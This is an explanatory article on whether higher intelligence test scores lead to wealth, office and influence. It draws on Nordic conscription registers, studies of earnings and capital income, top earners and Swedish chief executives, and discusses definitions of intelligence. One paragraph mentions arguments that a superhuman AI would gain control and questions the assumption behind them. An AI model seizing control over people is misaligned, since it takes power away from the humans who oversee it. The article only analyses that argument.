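# Does Intelligence Lead to Power? The Evidence on Wealth, Office and Influence

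## What would it mean for intelligence to lead to power?

Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants, and people hold it mainly through wealth, public office and influence over others. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science ask whether people who do well on mental tests end up with more of it, and how much more. Much of the best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces have tested most young men for decades and researchers can link the scores to tax records and election lists.

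Everyday observation suggests that few of the people who run the world are unintelligent. But the best physicists do not run it, and few heads of government could have had a career in physics. Earnings in Sweden follow a similar pattern. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used register data on 59,000 men and found that cognitive test scores rise strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then level off at a score that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. Whether this pattern counts as intelligence leading to power depends on how both terms are defined and how well anyone can measure them.

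### What intelligence tests measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an attempt by two AI researchers to define intelligence for machines, traces modern intelligence testing to the French psychologist Alfred Binet. In 1905 Binet put together 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, to assess children with learning problems. Tests for adults now cover vocabulary, arithmetic, short-term memory, spatial puzzles and reasoning about abstract patterns.

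These tasks seem to have little in common, but people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single factor behind all of them, which psychologists call general cognitive ability, or *g*. Researchers in this field usually mean *g* when they write "intelligence". *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) explains that one factor could not account for all the overlap between tests, so current models are hierarchies with *g* at the top and broad abilities below it, such as solving unfamiliar problems, knowledge of words and facts, and speed on simple tasks. Emotional intelligence appears in the leading model only as a "tentative" ability, and the usual tests leave it out, so a high scorer may or may not be good with people.

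According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test results. The rest comes from narrower abilities and error. The choice of tests has little effect on *g*. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues reported in 2004 that three sets of tests, given to the same people, produced *g* factors that were perfectly correlated, and *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five sets.

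*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* acknowledges that the cause of *g* is still unknown. Some psychologists think *g* is a real property of the mind that causes good performance across tests, while others treat it as a summary of that performance. A score can predict income on either view. But if *g* is only a summary, "his intelligence made him rich" means that several abilities, which happen to be correlated, made him rich.

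### Standard deviation, IQ and correlation

The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely a group spreads around its average. *The Danish Aging and Cognition (DanACo) cohort* (Grønkjær, Mortensen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,340 Danish men had an average height of 179.4 cm at their conscription examination, with a standard deviation of 6.7 cm. When a trait follows the bell curve, as height nearly does, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, or between 172.7 and 186.1 cm in this case. About one man in six is taller than that. Only about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average, or taller than 192.8 cm.

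An IQ score applies the same idea to test results. Test makers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation usually at 15 points, so about one person in six scores above 115 and one in 44 above 130. IQ gives a person's place among other people, so a man with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than a man with an IQ of 100. Legg and Hutter rejected this relative scale for machines because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology.

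A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.51 between Swedish men's test scores and their years of schooling. Men who scored one standard deviation above the mean therefore had, on average, about half a standard deviation more schooling than the mean, though many individuals had more or less than that. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in schooling that is linearly associated with test scores, here about 26 per cent.

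### The conscription scale

The Nordic armed forces sort conscripts into nine bands instead of reporting an IQ. The seven middle bands are each half a standard deviation wide, or 7.5 IQ points.

| Score | Share of test takers | Distance from the average | Rough IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4% | above +1.75σ | above 126 |
| 8 | 7% | +1.25σ to +1.75σ | 119 to 126 |
| 7 | 12% | +0.75σ to +1.25σ | 111 to 119 |
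| 6 | 17% | +0.25σ to +0.75σ | 104 to 111 |
| 5 | 20% | -0.25σ to +0.25σ | 96 to 104 |
| 4 | 17% | -0.75σ to -0.25σ | 89 to 96 |
| 3 | 12% | -1.25σ to -0.75σ | 81 to 89 |
| 2 | 7% | -1.75σ to -1.25σ | 74 to 81 |
| 1 | 4% | below -1.75σ | below 74 |

The top band of the Swedish scores groups the best man in 25 with the best in 10,000, which is a weakness for any study of power. The data can show that a group of ministers or executives scores well above average, but they cannot separate the very able from the exceptional. The tests themselves may also be imprecise at the top. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) describes an analysis of the Norwegian pattern test that found poor precision among high scorers. The Danish test separates high scorers better, since before 1998 fewer than one man in ten answered more than 85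 per cent of its questions correctly.

In other respects the data are unusually good. Dal Bó and colleagues study Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90 per cent of whom went through enlistment. Nearly all took the written test at 18 or 19. It covered problem solving, inductive reasoning, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical questions. Better results led to better military postings, so the men had a reason to try.

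These group tests are shorter than a full IQ test but rank people in much the same way. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite correlations with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard full-length test, of 0.82 for the Danish version and 0.72 for the Norwegian. The scores should still be interpreted cautiously, because the armed forces keep the tests secret and have published little on how well they work. Random error in a score usually makes its correlation with income or office look weaker than it is. The older records also cover almost no women, so most of the registers' evidence on intelligence and careers concerns men.

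### How well a score at 18 describes a person at 50

People seldom reach their greatest wealth or influence before middle age, so a conscript's score is useful only if it still describes him decades later. Breit and colleagues pooled 205 studies with 87,408 participants. Among people tested at 20 and again five years later, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. General intelligence was the most stable of the abilities they examined.

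Some studies cover most of a working life. Among those that Breit and colleagues cite, Rönnlund and colleagues (2015) found the highest correlations, 0.95 between ability at 18 and at 50, and 0.86 between 18 and 65. *Genes Determine Stability and the Environment Determines Change in Cognitive Ability* reports a lower correlation of 0.74 for 1,237 American men who took the same military test in early adulthood and again 35 years later. The lower figure is the safer guide for studies that use conscription registers, because they also rely on a single sitting. At that level of stability, men who scored 130 in youth would average about 122 in late middle age, still well above most of their contemporaries.

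Individuals can move much further. Grønkjær and colleagues retested Danish men on the conscription test they had taken an average of 44 years earlier, and the standard deviation of the change was 9.67 IQ points. If the changes follow a bell curve, almost a third of the men rose or fell by at least ten points relative to the average change. Some of that movement is measurement error. Only 14 per cent of the men invited took part, and they had scored higher in youth than those who did not.

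Nearly all of the men took the test before they had a career, and in Sweden generally before university, so money or office cannot have raised their scores. But family background, such as a prosperous home, may improve both a boy's score and his prospects, which is why Dal Bó and colleagues compare politicians with their siblings.

### Wealth, office and influence

Wealth is the easiest form of power to measure, but most studies measure income instead. Dal Bó and colleagues use annual disposable income from individual tax records, which include wages, pensions, benefits, business profits and returns on capital. Annual income is a poor measure of what a person owns. An entrepreneur whose shares have tripled in value may report a modest income until they sell. The gap between income and wealth is likely to be widest among the very rich, where the question of power is most interesting.

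Records of political office are clearer. Swedish parties must file ordered lists of their candidates, each with a personal identification code, so Dal Bó and colleagues could identify more than 200,000 people who ran for national or municipal office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. The records leave little doubt about who held which post, but it is harder to tell how much power each post carried. Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities run schools, child care and elderly care and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Most municipal councillors, though, serve in their spare time and are paid only for meetings. Party strategists, senior civil servants and donors do not appear on the lists unless they stand for election.

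Influence over other people is the hardest of the three to measure because there is no official record of it. Researchers ask members of a group to rate one another, note who takes charge of a shared task, or count how many subordinates a manager has. Ratings also reflect liking and reputation, and a count of subordinates is close to a measure of office.

The Swedish army's leadership score is a possible cause of power rather than a measure of it, because it forecasts how a young man would lead before he has led anyone. A psychologist interviews each conscript who scored 5 or more on the cognitive test and grades him from 1 to 9 on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Economists call such traits noncognitive ability. The leadership score correlates at 0.34 with the cognitive score. The psychologist sees the cognitive result before the interview, which may raise the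 correlation, but excluding low scorers probably lowers it.

Weak measures of power can distort the measured link between intelligence and power, even if the intelligence tests are good. If income is a rough proxy for wealth, or a seat in parliament for political power, a modest correlation with test scores may understate the true link. It may also overstate the link if intelligence helps people win titles and salaries more than it helps them get their way.

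### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

AI researchers often use "intelligence" in a different sense. Legg and Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, looked for what expert definitions had in common and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that they examined more than 70 other definitions in the process.

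They also gave the idea a mathematical form. An agent π has the intelligence

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this weighting, which rests on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

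On this account, intelligence is the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those abilities may be. That suits a comparison between humans and machines, which may succeed by different means, but it causes trouble when someone asks whether intelligence leads to success. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recounts being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and added that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

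If power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, and intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then the two are the same thing. Stalin's power would prove his intelligence, and his intelligence would in turn explain his power. Neither a dull dictator nor a brilliant inventor who died poor could count as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence leads to power.

Legg and Hutter's own definition is less open to the charge of circularity. It sums an agent's performance over a vast range of environments, and the agent brings to each only its way of choosing what to do. Stalin's party, police and army belong to one environment, the Soviet Union of his day, and his success there is little evidence of how he would have fared in a laboratory or as a newcomer in a foreign town. Legg and Hutter also saw the risk in judging intelligence by results, remarking that if success were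 measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. But nobody can test a person in thousands of environments. In practice an observer has the record of one life, and judging intelligence from that record makes the reasoning circular again.

Test scores avoid most of this circularity. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, which keeps the score separate from the career. A conscript's score on number series and word meanings doesn't depend on his later salary or office, so the two can turn out to be unrelated. Some circularity remains because psychologists have long judged tests partly by how well they predict success at school, though success at school is very different from wealth or political office.

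Many arguments that a superhuman AI, a system better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, would gain control depend on the assumption that intelligence brings power. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the assumption is true by definition, but it doesn't help us predict what a system that excels at science or programming could obtain. Researchers can, however, check whether people with higher test scores tend to have more power.

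## Do more intelligent people earn more and own more?

People with higher test scores earn more on average, though the link is loose. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints a 2007 meta-analysis that researchers still cite. It pools the results of longitudinal studies only, which test people when they are young and record their education, occupation and income years later.

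Strenze found 49 data sets with test scores, 36 of them from the United States. In the most suitable samples, people took the test before the age of 19 on average and researchers recorded their success after 29. The table compares intelligence in those samples with other predictors, and all the correlations are corrected for measurement error.

| Predictor | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
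| Intelligence | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Parents' status (education, occupation and living standard combined) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Parents' income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Test scores predict schooling much better than they predict income, and school grades hardly predict income at all. Nothing else predicts income very well either. When Ng and colleagues pooled studies of salaries in 2005, the best predictor was level of education, with a correlation of only 0.29. The correlation for intelligence was 0.27, based on eight studies that tended to sample workers from single firms or occupations. Bowles, Gintis and Osborne's 2001 estimate for intelligence was lower, at 0.15, but it came from studies that had already controlled for other influences on income.

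The correlation between intelligence and income depends heavily on the age at which researchers record income. In Strenze's data it is 0.01 for people in their early twenties, 0.20 in the late twenties and 0.31 in the late thirties, then falls to about 0.24. This is presumably partly because able people stay in education longer and start earning later. The country may matter too. When Strenze compared young adults in Estonia and the United States, ability predicted success better than social origin did among the Americans. In Estonia the two were much closer, and social origin seemed to predict occupation better.

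Swedish registers show nearly the same relationship in a far larger sample. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, matched the conscription scores of almost 1.2 million men with their average earnings from 2005 to 2007, when the men were between 30 and 56. Men who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 20 per cent more. Scores and year of birth together accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in log earnings, which implies a correlation between scores and log earnings of at most about 0.22. The effect had barely changed since the 1990s. Few women have conscription scores, so Bastani and colleagues used school grades to compare the sexes, and found that higher grades went with higher earnings to roughly the same extent for both.

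### What the correlation is worth in money

Suppose incomes in a country average €40,000, with a standard deviation of €20,000. If intelligence and income correlate at 0.23, people with an IQ of 115 will on average earn 0.23 of a standard deviation more than the mean. That is 0.23 × €20,000, or €4,600, so their average income is €44,600.

Their incomes still vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of about €19,500. If one person with an IQ of 115 and another with an IQ of 100 were picked at random, the first would have the higher income about 57 times out of 100. For IQs of 130 and 100, it would be about 63 times out of 100. These odds assume that incomes follow a bell curve, but real incomes do so only roughly, and only after a logarithmic transformation.

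Differences between large groups can still be substantial. If earnings rise by 20 per cent with each standard deviation of IQ, Swedish men with an IQ of 115 would typically earn about 44 per cent more than men with an IQ of 85. This average is a poor guide to the highest-paid men, because Keuschnigg and colleagues found that scores stop rising with pay at the top.

### Do intelligent people own more?

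One well-known study found that people with higher IQs earned more, but it found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth, which is what a person owns minus what they owe. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used a survey that had followed a large group of American baby boomers since their youth. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the correlation between intelligence and income as 0.30, among 7,403 people. After Zagorsky allowed for other factors, each extra IQ point still went with $234 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,500 to $9,200 for 15 points. High scorers did not reliably avoid financial distress, such as unpaid bills, bankruptcy or credit cards at their limit. The relationship between IQ and distress was curved, and over part of the range a higher score went with more trouble.

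Zagorsky overstated his result when he said, in Ohio State University's press release *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth." According to the same release, he compared people in similar circumstances, and schooling was evidently one of those circumstances. He estimated that an additional year of school, beyond a certain point, was worth more than $2,200 in net worth, while a divorce cost more than $28,000 (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). If intelligence makes people richer partly by keeping them in school, a comparison of equally educated people leaves out that part of its effect.

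*Cognitive Ability Has Powerful, Widespread and Robust Effects on Social Stratification* (Marks, 2022) later found the opposite, using the same survey and another of a younger generation. Among people aged about 35, one standard deviation of ability was associated with 43 per cent more wealth in the older group and 25 per cent more in the younger, after adjusting for family background, education and occupation. These figures exclude people whose debts matched or exceeded their assets. They are also percentages, whereas estimates in dollars depend heavily on a few very large fortunes. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and they make the American survey weak evidence for either conclusion.

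Swedish tax records support Marks. Bastani and colleagues studied capital income, meaning interest, dividends and profits from selling shares or property. It is an imperfect guide to wealth, but people must own assets to receive much of it. Capital income rose about three times as steeply with ability as earnings did. Each standard deviation of ability was associated with 75 per cent more capital income. The paper gives the figure as 60 per cent because it treats a logarithmic coefficient of 0.56 as a percentage.

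Although capital income rose more steeply with scores than earnings did, scores and year of birth accounted for 5.2 per cent of its variation, almost the same as for earnings, because capital income is much more unequal. The estimate leaves out the roughly one in four men who had no capital income. Since men with higher scores were also more likely to have some, the estimate probably understates the link between scores and capital income.

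*Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality* (Barth, Papageorge and Thom, 2020) also provides evidence against Zagorsky's conclusion. The study used a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical associations between many genetic variants and years of schooling. Americans with higher scores had more wealth at retirement, and their education and earnings did not fully explain the difference. Barth and colleagues then examined inheritances, attitudes to risk, planning horizons and beliefs about the economy, and concluded that people with higher scores are wealthier partly because they are better at making complicated financial decisions.

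It is less clear how much of this reflects intelligence. A genetic tendency towards long schooling may come from persistence or an interest in books as well as ability. *Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warned that the paper is not mainly about IQ. People with high genetic scores also tend to have parents with high scores, who may have given them a wealthier start.

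### Inheritance, saving and investment

Two people with the same pay can end up with very different amounts of wealth. A household's wealth grows through saving, inheritance and the return on what it already owns. Someone who saves €4,000 a year for thirty years will have about €162,000 if the money earns 2 per cent a year, and about €266,000 if it earns 5 per cent. Intelligence could affect saving, inheritance and returns differently.

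Inheritance explains little of the Swedish result. Bastani and colleagues had records of bequests for men who became heirs between 2001 and 2005. Those who received something had nearly twice the capital income of those who received nothing, but allowing for the bequest reduced the coefficient for ability only from 0.58 to 0.55. The records omit earlier inheritances and gifts from living parents. Saving explains somewhat more. Allowing for savings over the previous five years reduced the coefficient by about a fifth, though Bastani and colleagues had to estimate those savings from a survey of household spending.

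More able men also earned higher returns. Listed shares returned an average of 15.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2007, and men who scored one standard deviation higher earned 0.83 of a percentage point more on average. Over thirty years, that difference would make a portfolio about a quarter larger. But prices were rising rapidly in those years, so men who took more risk would have done better whether or not they chose well. Ability accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in returns on shares. The difference was much smaller in housing, where the average return was 14.6 per cent and men who scored one standard deviation higher earned 0.14 of a point more.

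*The Capital Advantage* (Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, found some truth in both explanations. People of higher ability hold more risky assets and are better at picking shares with high returns. They also save more and are less likely to live from payday to payday.

In Finland, people with higher IQ scores were much more likely to own shares, and so to benefit from any returns. *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) linked conscripts' scores to records of who owned shares. The sample was nearly 160,000 tests from two provinces around Helsinki, according to CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012), a summary for investment professionals. Share ownership rose at every step up the IQ scale, even after controlling for wealth, income, age and occupation. Offsetting Behaviour's *IQ and stock market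 participation* (2009), a post on an economist's blog, reports that being in the lowest tenth for IQ reduced share ownership 1.5 times as much as being in the lowest tenth for income.

Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also holds among affluent Finns. Low scorers may stay out of the stock market partly because investing pays them less. CFA Institute reports that those who do invest earn lower returns for the risk they take. The same three economists examined individual trades in *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012) and found that high scorers were better at choosing shares and at timing when to buy and sell. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

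Financial knowledge is one likely reason for these differences. Callis, Gerrans and colleagues (2023) describe its correlation with intelligence as typically moderate to large, strong enough that they ask whether financial literacy is itself a cognitive ability.

### Is ability the cause?

Strenze distinguishes three explanations for the correlation between intelligence test scores and success. Ability may help people solve the problems they face in building a good career. A prosperous home may raise both the score and career success, in which case the score has no effect of its own. Or colleges and employers may select people by their test results, so that a high score improves their prospects regardless of what it measures. American colleges, for example, rely on admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ.

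The figures in the table suggest that home background is not the whole explanation. If parents' status were the only link between test scores and income, scores would be just an indirect sign of status and would correlate with income less strongly than status does. The correlation is 0.23 for scores and 0.18 for parents' status. Strenze also found many studies in which ability still predicted success after controlling for parents' education, occupation and income, the number of siblings, or the absence of one parent. In most of them, family background also had an effect of its own. Critics of such studies reply that the usual measures of background are crude, and that surveys do not record much of what parents do for their children.

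Comparing brothers avoids part of this problem, since they usually grow up in the same home with the same parents. In families where Bastani and colleagues could compare brothers, the coefficient for earnings fell from 0.18 to 0.14. A man who scores one standard deviation above his brother therefore earns about 15 per cent more, compared with 20 per cent for the same gap between men in general. For capital income, the coefficient fell much further, from 0.58 to 0.34, but the higher-scoring brother still receives about 40 per cent more.

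Family background accounts for roughly a fifth of the link between intelligence and earnings, and two-fifths of the link between intelligence and capital income. Parents' incomes show the same pattern. Allowing for parents' earnings from work reduced the coefficient for sons' earnings by only 6 per cent, while allowing for parents' capital income reduced the coefficient for sons' capital income by almost 20 per cent, though in a much smaller group of men. Wealthy parents may pass on knowledge of investments as well as money.

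Comparing brothers can overstate the effect of ability, because brothers inherit different mixes of their parents' genes and the one with the higher score may also be healthier or more persistent. Random error in the tests makes the comparison understate the effect, because it makes up a larger share of the difference between two brothers than of the difference between two strangers. Other evidence also points to a real effect. Grinblatt and colleagues found that the effect of IQ on share ownership remained when they compared siblings, and *More than general intelligence*, which analyses two American surveys, cites three earlier family studies that suggest intelligence has a causal effect on social and economic success.

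Most of the effect on earnings seems to come through education and choice of job. When Bastani and colleagues compared men with the same level and field of education, the coefficient for earnings fell from 0.18 to 0.08. It fell to 0.03 when the men also had the same occupation, out of 113, so one standard deviation of ability meant about 3 per cent more pay. The coefficient for capital income fell from 0.56 to 0.26 and then to 0.17 in the same comparisons.

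Ability helps a man get his degree and his job, so part of the reduction from controlling for education and occupation is still an effect of ability. But persistence and parental pressure also keep people in education, and some of the reward for a degree may go to the certificate rather than to anything learned. The true effect of ability on earnings probably lies between the small figure that remains and the full 20 per cent.

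Education appears to make people wealthier independently of their ability. Girshina (2019), in *Wealth, savings, and returns over the life cycle*, used Swedish registers and found that education had a large and lasting effect on net wealth. Girshina controlled for ability, compared siblings, and studied a reform that lengthened compulsory schooling. Norwegian economists who studied a similar reform of the 1960s found that extra schooling raised earnings but not the returns on people's investments. That would fit the Swedish finding that schooling and occupation account for less of the link between ability and capital income than of the link between ability and earnings.

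### How much remains unexplained

A correlation of 0.23 means that intelligence scores leave about 95 per cent of the differences in income unexplained, and the share is the same for earnings in the Swedish registers. Among Swedish men, intelligence scores, education, occupation and year of birth together accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in earnings and 12 per cent in capital income.

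Some of the remainder comes from abilities that a single overall score does not measure separately. *More than general intelligence* separated *g* from three narrower skills, called tech, speed, and math-verbal. These skills also predicted income, even between siblings, and were 30 to 57 per cent as important as *g* for success overall.

Personality also accounts for some of the differences in income. In the Swedish data, noncognitive ability, as scored by army psychologists, mattered about as much as cognitive ability for earnings but only half as much for capital income. The psychologists based these scores on interviews with young men whose upbringing had already shaped them, so there are the same doubts about cause and effect as with IQ.

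Carvalho, van Alten and colleagues (2026), in *Random Genetic Variation Links Personality to Earnings and Wealth*, found a way to reduce those doubts. Each parent carries two copies of each gene and passes on one at random. By comparing people's polygenic scores with their parents' scores, they isolated the part due to chance, which is unrelated to the home. They did this for about 39,000 Dutch people and linked the results to 19 years of tax records.

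A one-standard-deviation increase in the genetic score for emotional stability raised annual earnings by 3.3 per cent and household wealth by 3.2 per cent. A higher score for conscientiousness raised wealth by about 2 per cent. These effects look small partly because the genetic scores are weak predictors. The score for emotional stability shifted the trait, as measured by a questionnaire, by only 0.14 of a standard deviation. About half of the effect on earnings rank remained after adjusting for genes associated with schooling, cognitive performance and depression. The genetic score for cognitive performance is also a weak predictor, so the remaining effect may still partly reflect intelligence.

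## How intelligent are the highest earners and chief executives?

The best-paid men in Sweden, Finland and Norway scored roughly one standard deviation above average on their conscription tests, or an IQ of about 115. Men who run large Swedish companies scored about the same. Researchers disagree about whether scores keep rising towards the very top of the pay scale. Estimates for American executives and billionaires are much higher, but they are inferred from the colleges these people attended, not from their own test results.

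### The plateau among Swedish earners

Keuschnigg and colleagues began with the 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept those who had taken a compulsory conscription test at 18 or 19 and whose wages they could follow for eleven years around age 40. That left 59,387 men, about one in eleven, according to the passage on data quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a post on a lawyer's blog. They averaged each man's wages over the eleven years, which prevents a single good year from putting him among the top earners.

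Most studies group people by test score and compare their earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues wanted to know how able the highly paid are, so they grouped men by wage and compared their test scores. They found that scores levelled off above about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year and dipped slightly among the top 1 per cent of earners.

That top group contains only about 590 men. If their scores vary as widely as those of the whole sample, random error could move their average by about 1.2 IQ points in either direction, so the slight dip may be due to chance. The plateau is much less likely to be due to chance because it covers the top tenth of earners, or almost 6,000 men.

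Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores.

Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau, and they attribute it to family background and luck. Children of elite families have contacts and other advantages that help them into the best-paid jobs whatever their scores. Luck matters because early success makes later success easier, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. A man who happens to join a growing firm at 25 may get an early promotion that helps him get the next one, and by 40 he may be far ahead of an equally able man who joined a different firm.

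Oikofuge's blog essay *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes Denrell and Liu's 2012 mathematical model behind this argument. Each simulated person has a fixed level of skill and makes a series of attempts. When the attempts are independent, the number of successes rises with skill. Denrell and Liu then let each success raise the chance of the next one. Moderately skilled people who succeed early can then match the most skilled, who were already succeeding most of the time and gain little from the boost. Moderate skill is also far more common, so people with extreme success are less skilled on average than people with fairly high success.

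The Swedish wage curve looks much like this model's output, but the resemblance is weak evidence for the explanation because conscription and wage records contain no measure of luck. In a University of Amsterdam statement (2023), the researchers said only that luck "probably plays a major role here", along with the social environment someone was born into.

### A steeper curve in Finland and Norway

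About three weeks after the Swedish study appeared, the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish records and found no plateau. His paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), uses the test results of men born between 1962 and 1974 and their average earnings at ages 35 to 45. The strictest sample included only the 336,000 men with a test score and all eleven years of earnings. Finnish conscripts take three tests of 40 multiple-choice questions each, covering visual patterns, words and arithmetic.

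The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Scores barely change up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then start to rise. Above the 90th percentile, the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one gets steeper. Finns at the 80th percentile of earnings ranked, on average, at the 60th percentile of test takers, and those at the 90th ranked at the 68th. The top 1 per cent of Finnish earners ranked at the 80th, and 29 per cent of them had scored in the highest of the nine bands. In Sweden, the share of earners in the highest band stops rising at the 90th percentile of earnings and falls sharply above the 97th.

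Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in a larger study of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that test scores rose with earnings along almost the same steep curve in both countries. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent. Scores also varied less among top earners. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

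The top 1 per cent of earners score about one standard deviation above the median earner, at an IQ of about 115, which one man in six reaches. For this group, at least, the blog post overstates the case when it takes these results as support for the view that the very top performers in virtually any field are "extremely smart". The Nordic studies agree fairly well about how able the best-paid men are, but they differ over one part of the curve, where scores rise by five or six IQ points in Finland and do not rise at all in Sweden.

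### What could produce opposite shapes

The top band of the Swedish scale does not separate the very able from the exceptional, and such a ceiling can flatten a curve. But it cannot explain why the share of men in that band falls among the highest Swedish earners. Finland also uses a nine-band scale, and the curve still steepened at the top when Terviö plotted the bands instead of the detailed scores. The steepening therefore does not depend on the detailed scores, which might exaggerate the link because they give more weight to the tests that best predict earnings.

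The way the studies measured income is a more promising explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues counted only wages, while Terviö also counted income from self-employment, though leaving it out made little difference to his results. Neither study counted capital income, and business owners can often choose whether to take their profits as salary or dividends. If able Swedish owners favour dividends, they will drop out of the top wage group and leave less able salaried men behind. Bastani and colleagues found that ability predicts capital income much more strongly than earnings in Sweden, so a ranking by wages may well leave out some of the ablest rich men. But Finnish taxes also encourage owners to take profits as capital income, so this explanation works only if the shift to capital income is larger in Sweden or more concentrated among able owners.

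The Finnish wage data also have a flaw, because they replace each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median for that group. Statistical agencies often mask very high incomes to protect privacy or for other administrative reasons. The replacement affects almost 90 per cent of the yearly wages of the highest-earning men. It should make the curve look flatter at the top, so the true curve may be even steeper.

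The Swedish and Finnish tests also differ in coverage. Swedish men took the test before military service, and about 94 per cent of each cohort enlisted. Finns take it in the first weeks of service, so men who were exempt or chose civilian service have no score, including about 15 per cent of the top Finnish earners. Including these missing men would lower the average for the top 1 per cent from the 80th percentile to the 68th, and so flatten the curve, only if practically all of them had scored at the very bottom. Terviö also considers whether future top earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test, but it is hard to see why this would happen only in Sweden.

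*IQ & Income*, a blog post by persistentruminator, suggests that the conflict comes from comparing men at different stages of their careers. In the post's interpretation of the Swedish charts, scores level off most clearly among men ten years into their careers. After twenty years, scores still rise with pay near the top, though more slowly. Career stage cannot explain much of the conflict, however, because the main Swedish result and Terviö's both use earnings around age 40.

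Terviö called the difference "a mystery". It is also a problem for the explanation Keuschnigg and colleagues prefer. Finland and Norway have rich families and lucky breaks too, so these alone cannot explain a plateau that appears only in Sweden.

### Chief executives of Swedish companies

Chief executives have power beyond their pay, because they decide how a company spends its money and whom it employs. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied the conscription records of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978 in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018). About 26,000 of the men ran a company with at least five employees at some point between 2004 and 2010. The table gives average annual pay and average scores on the nine-point scale, where one point is worth about 7.5 IQ points.

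| Group | Number of men | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score | Pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 400 |
| Chief executives, assets under 100 million kronor | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 752 |
| Chief executives, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 1,773 |
| Chief executives, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 3,402 |
| Chief executives, over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 6,219 |
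| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 | 834 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 | 572 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 | 761 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 6.21 | 1,071 |

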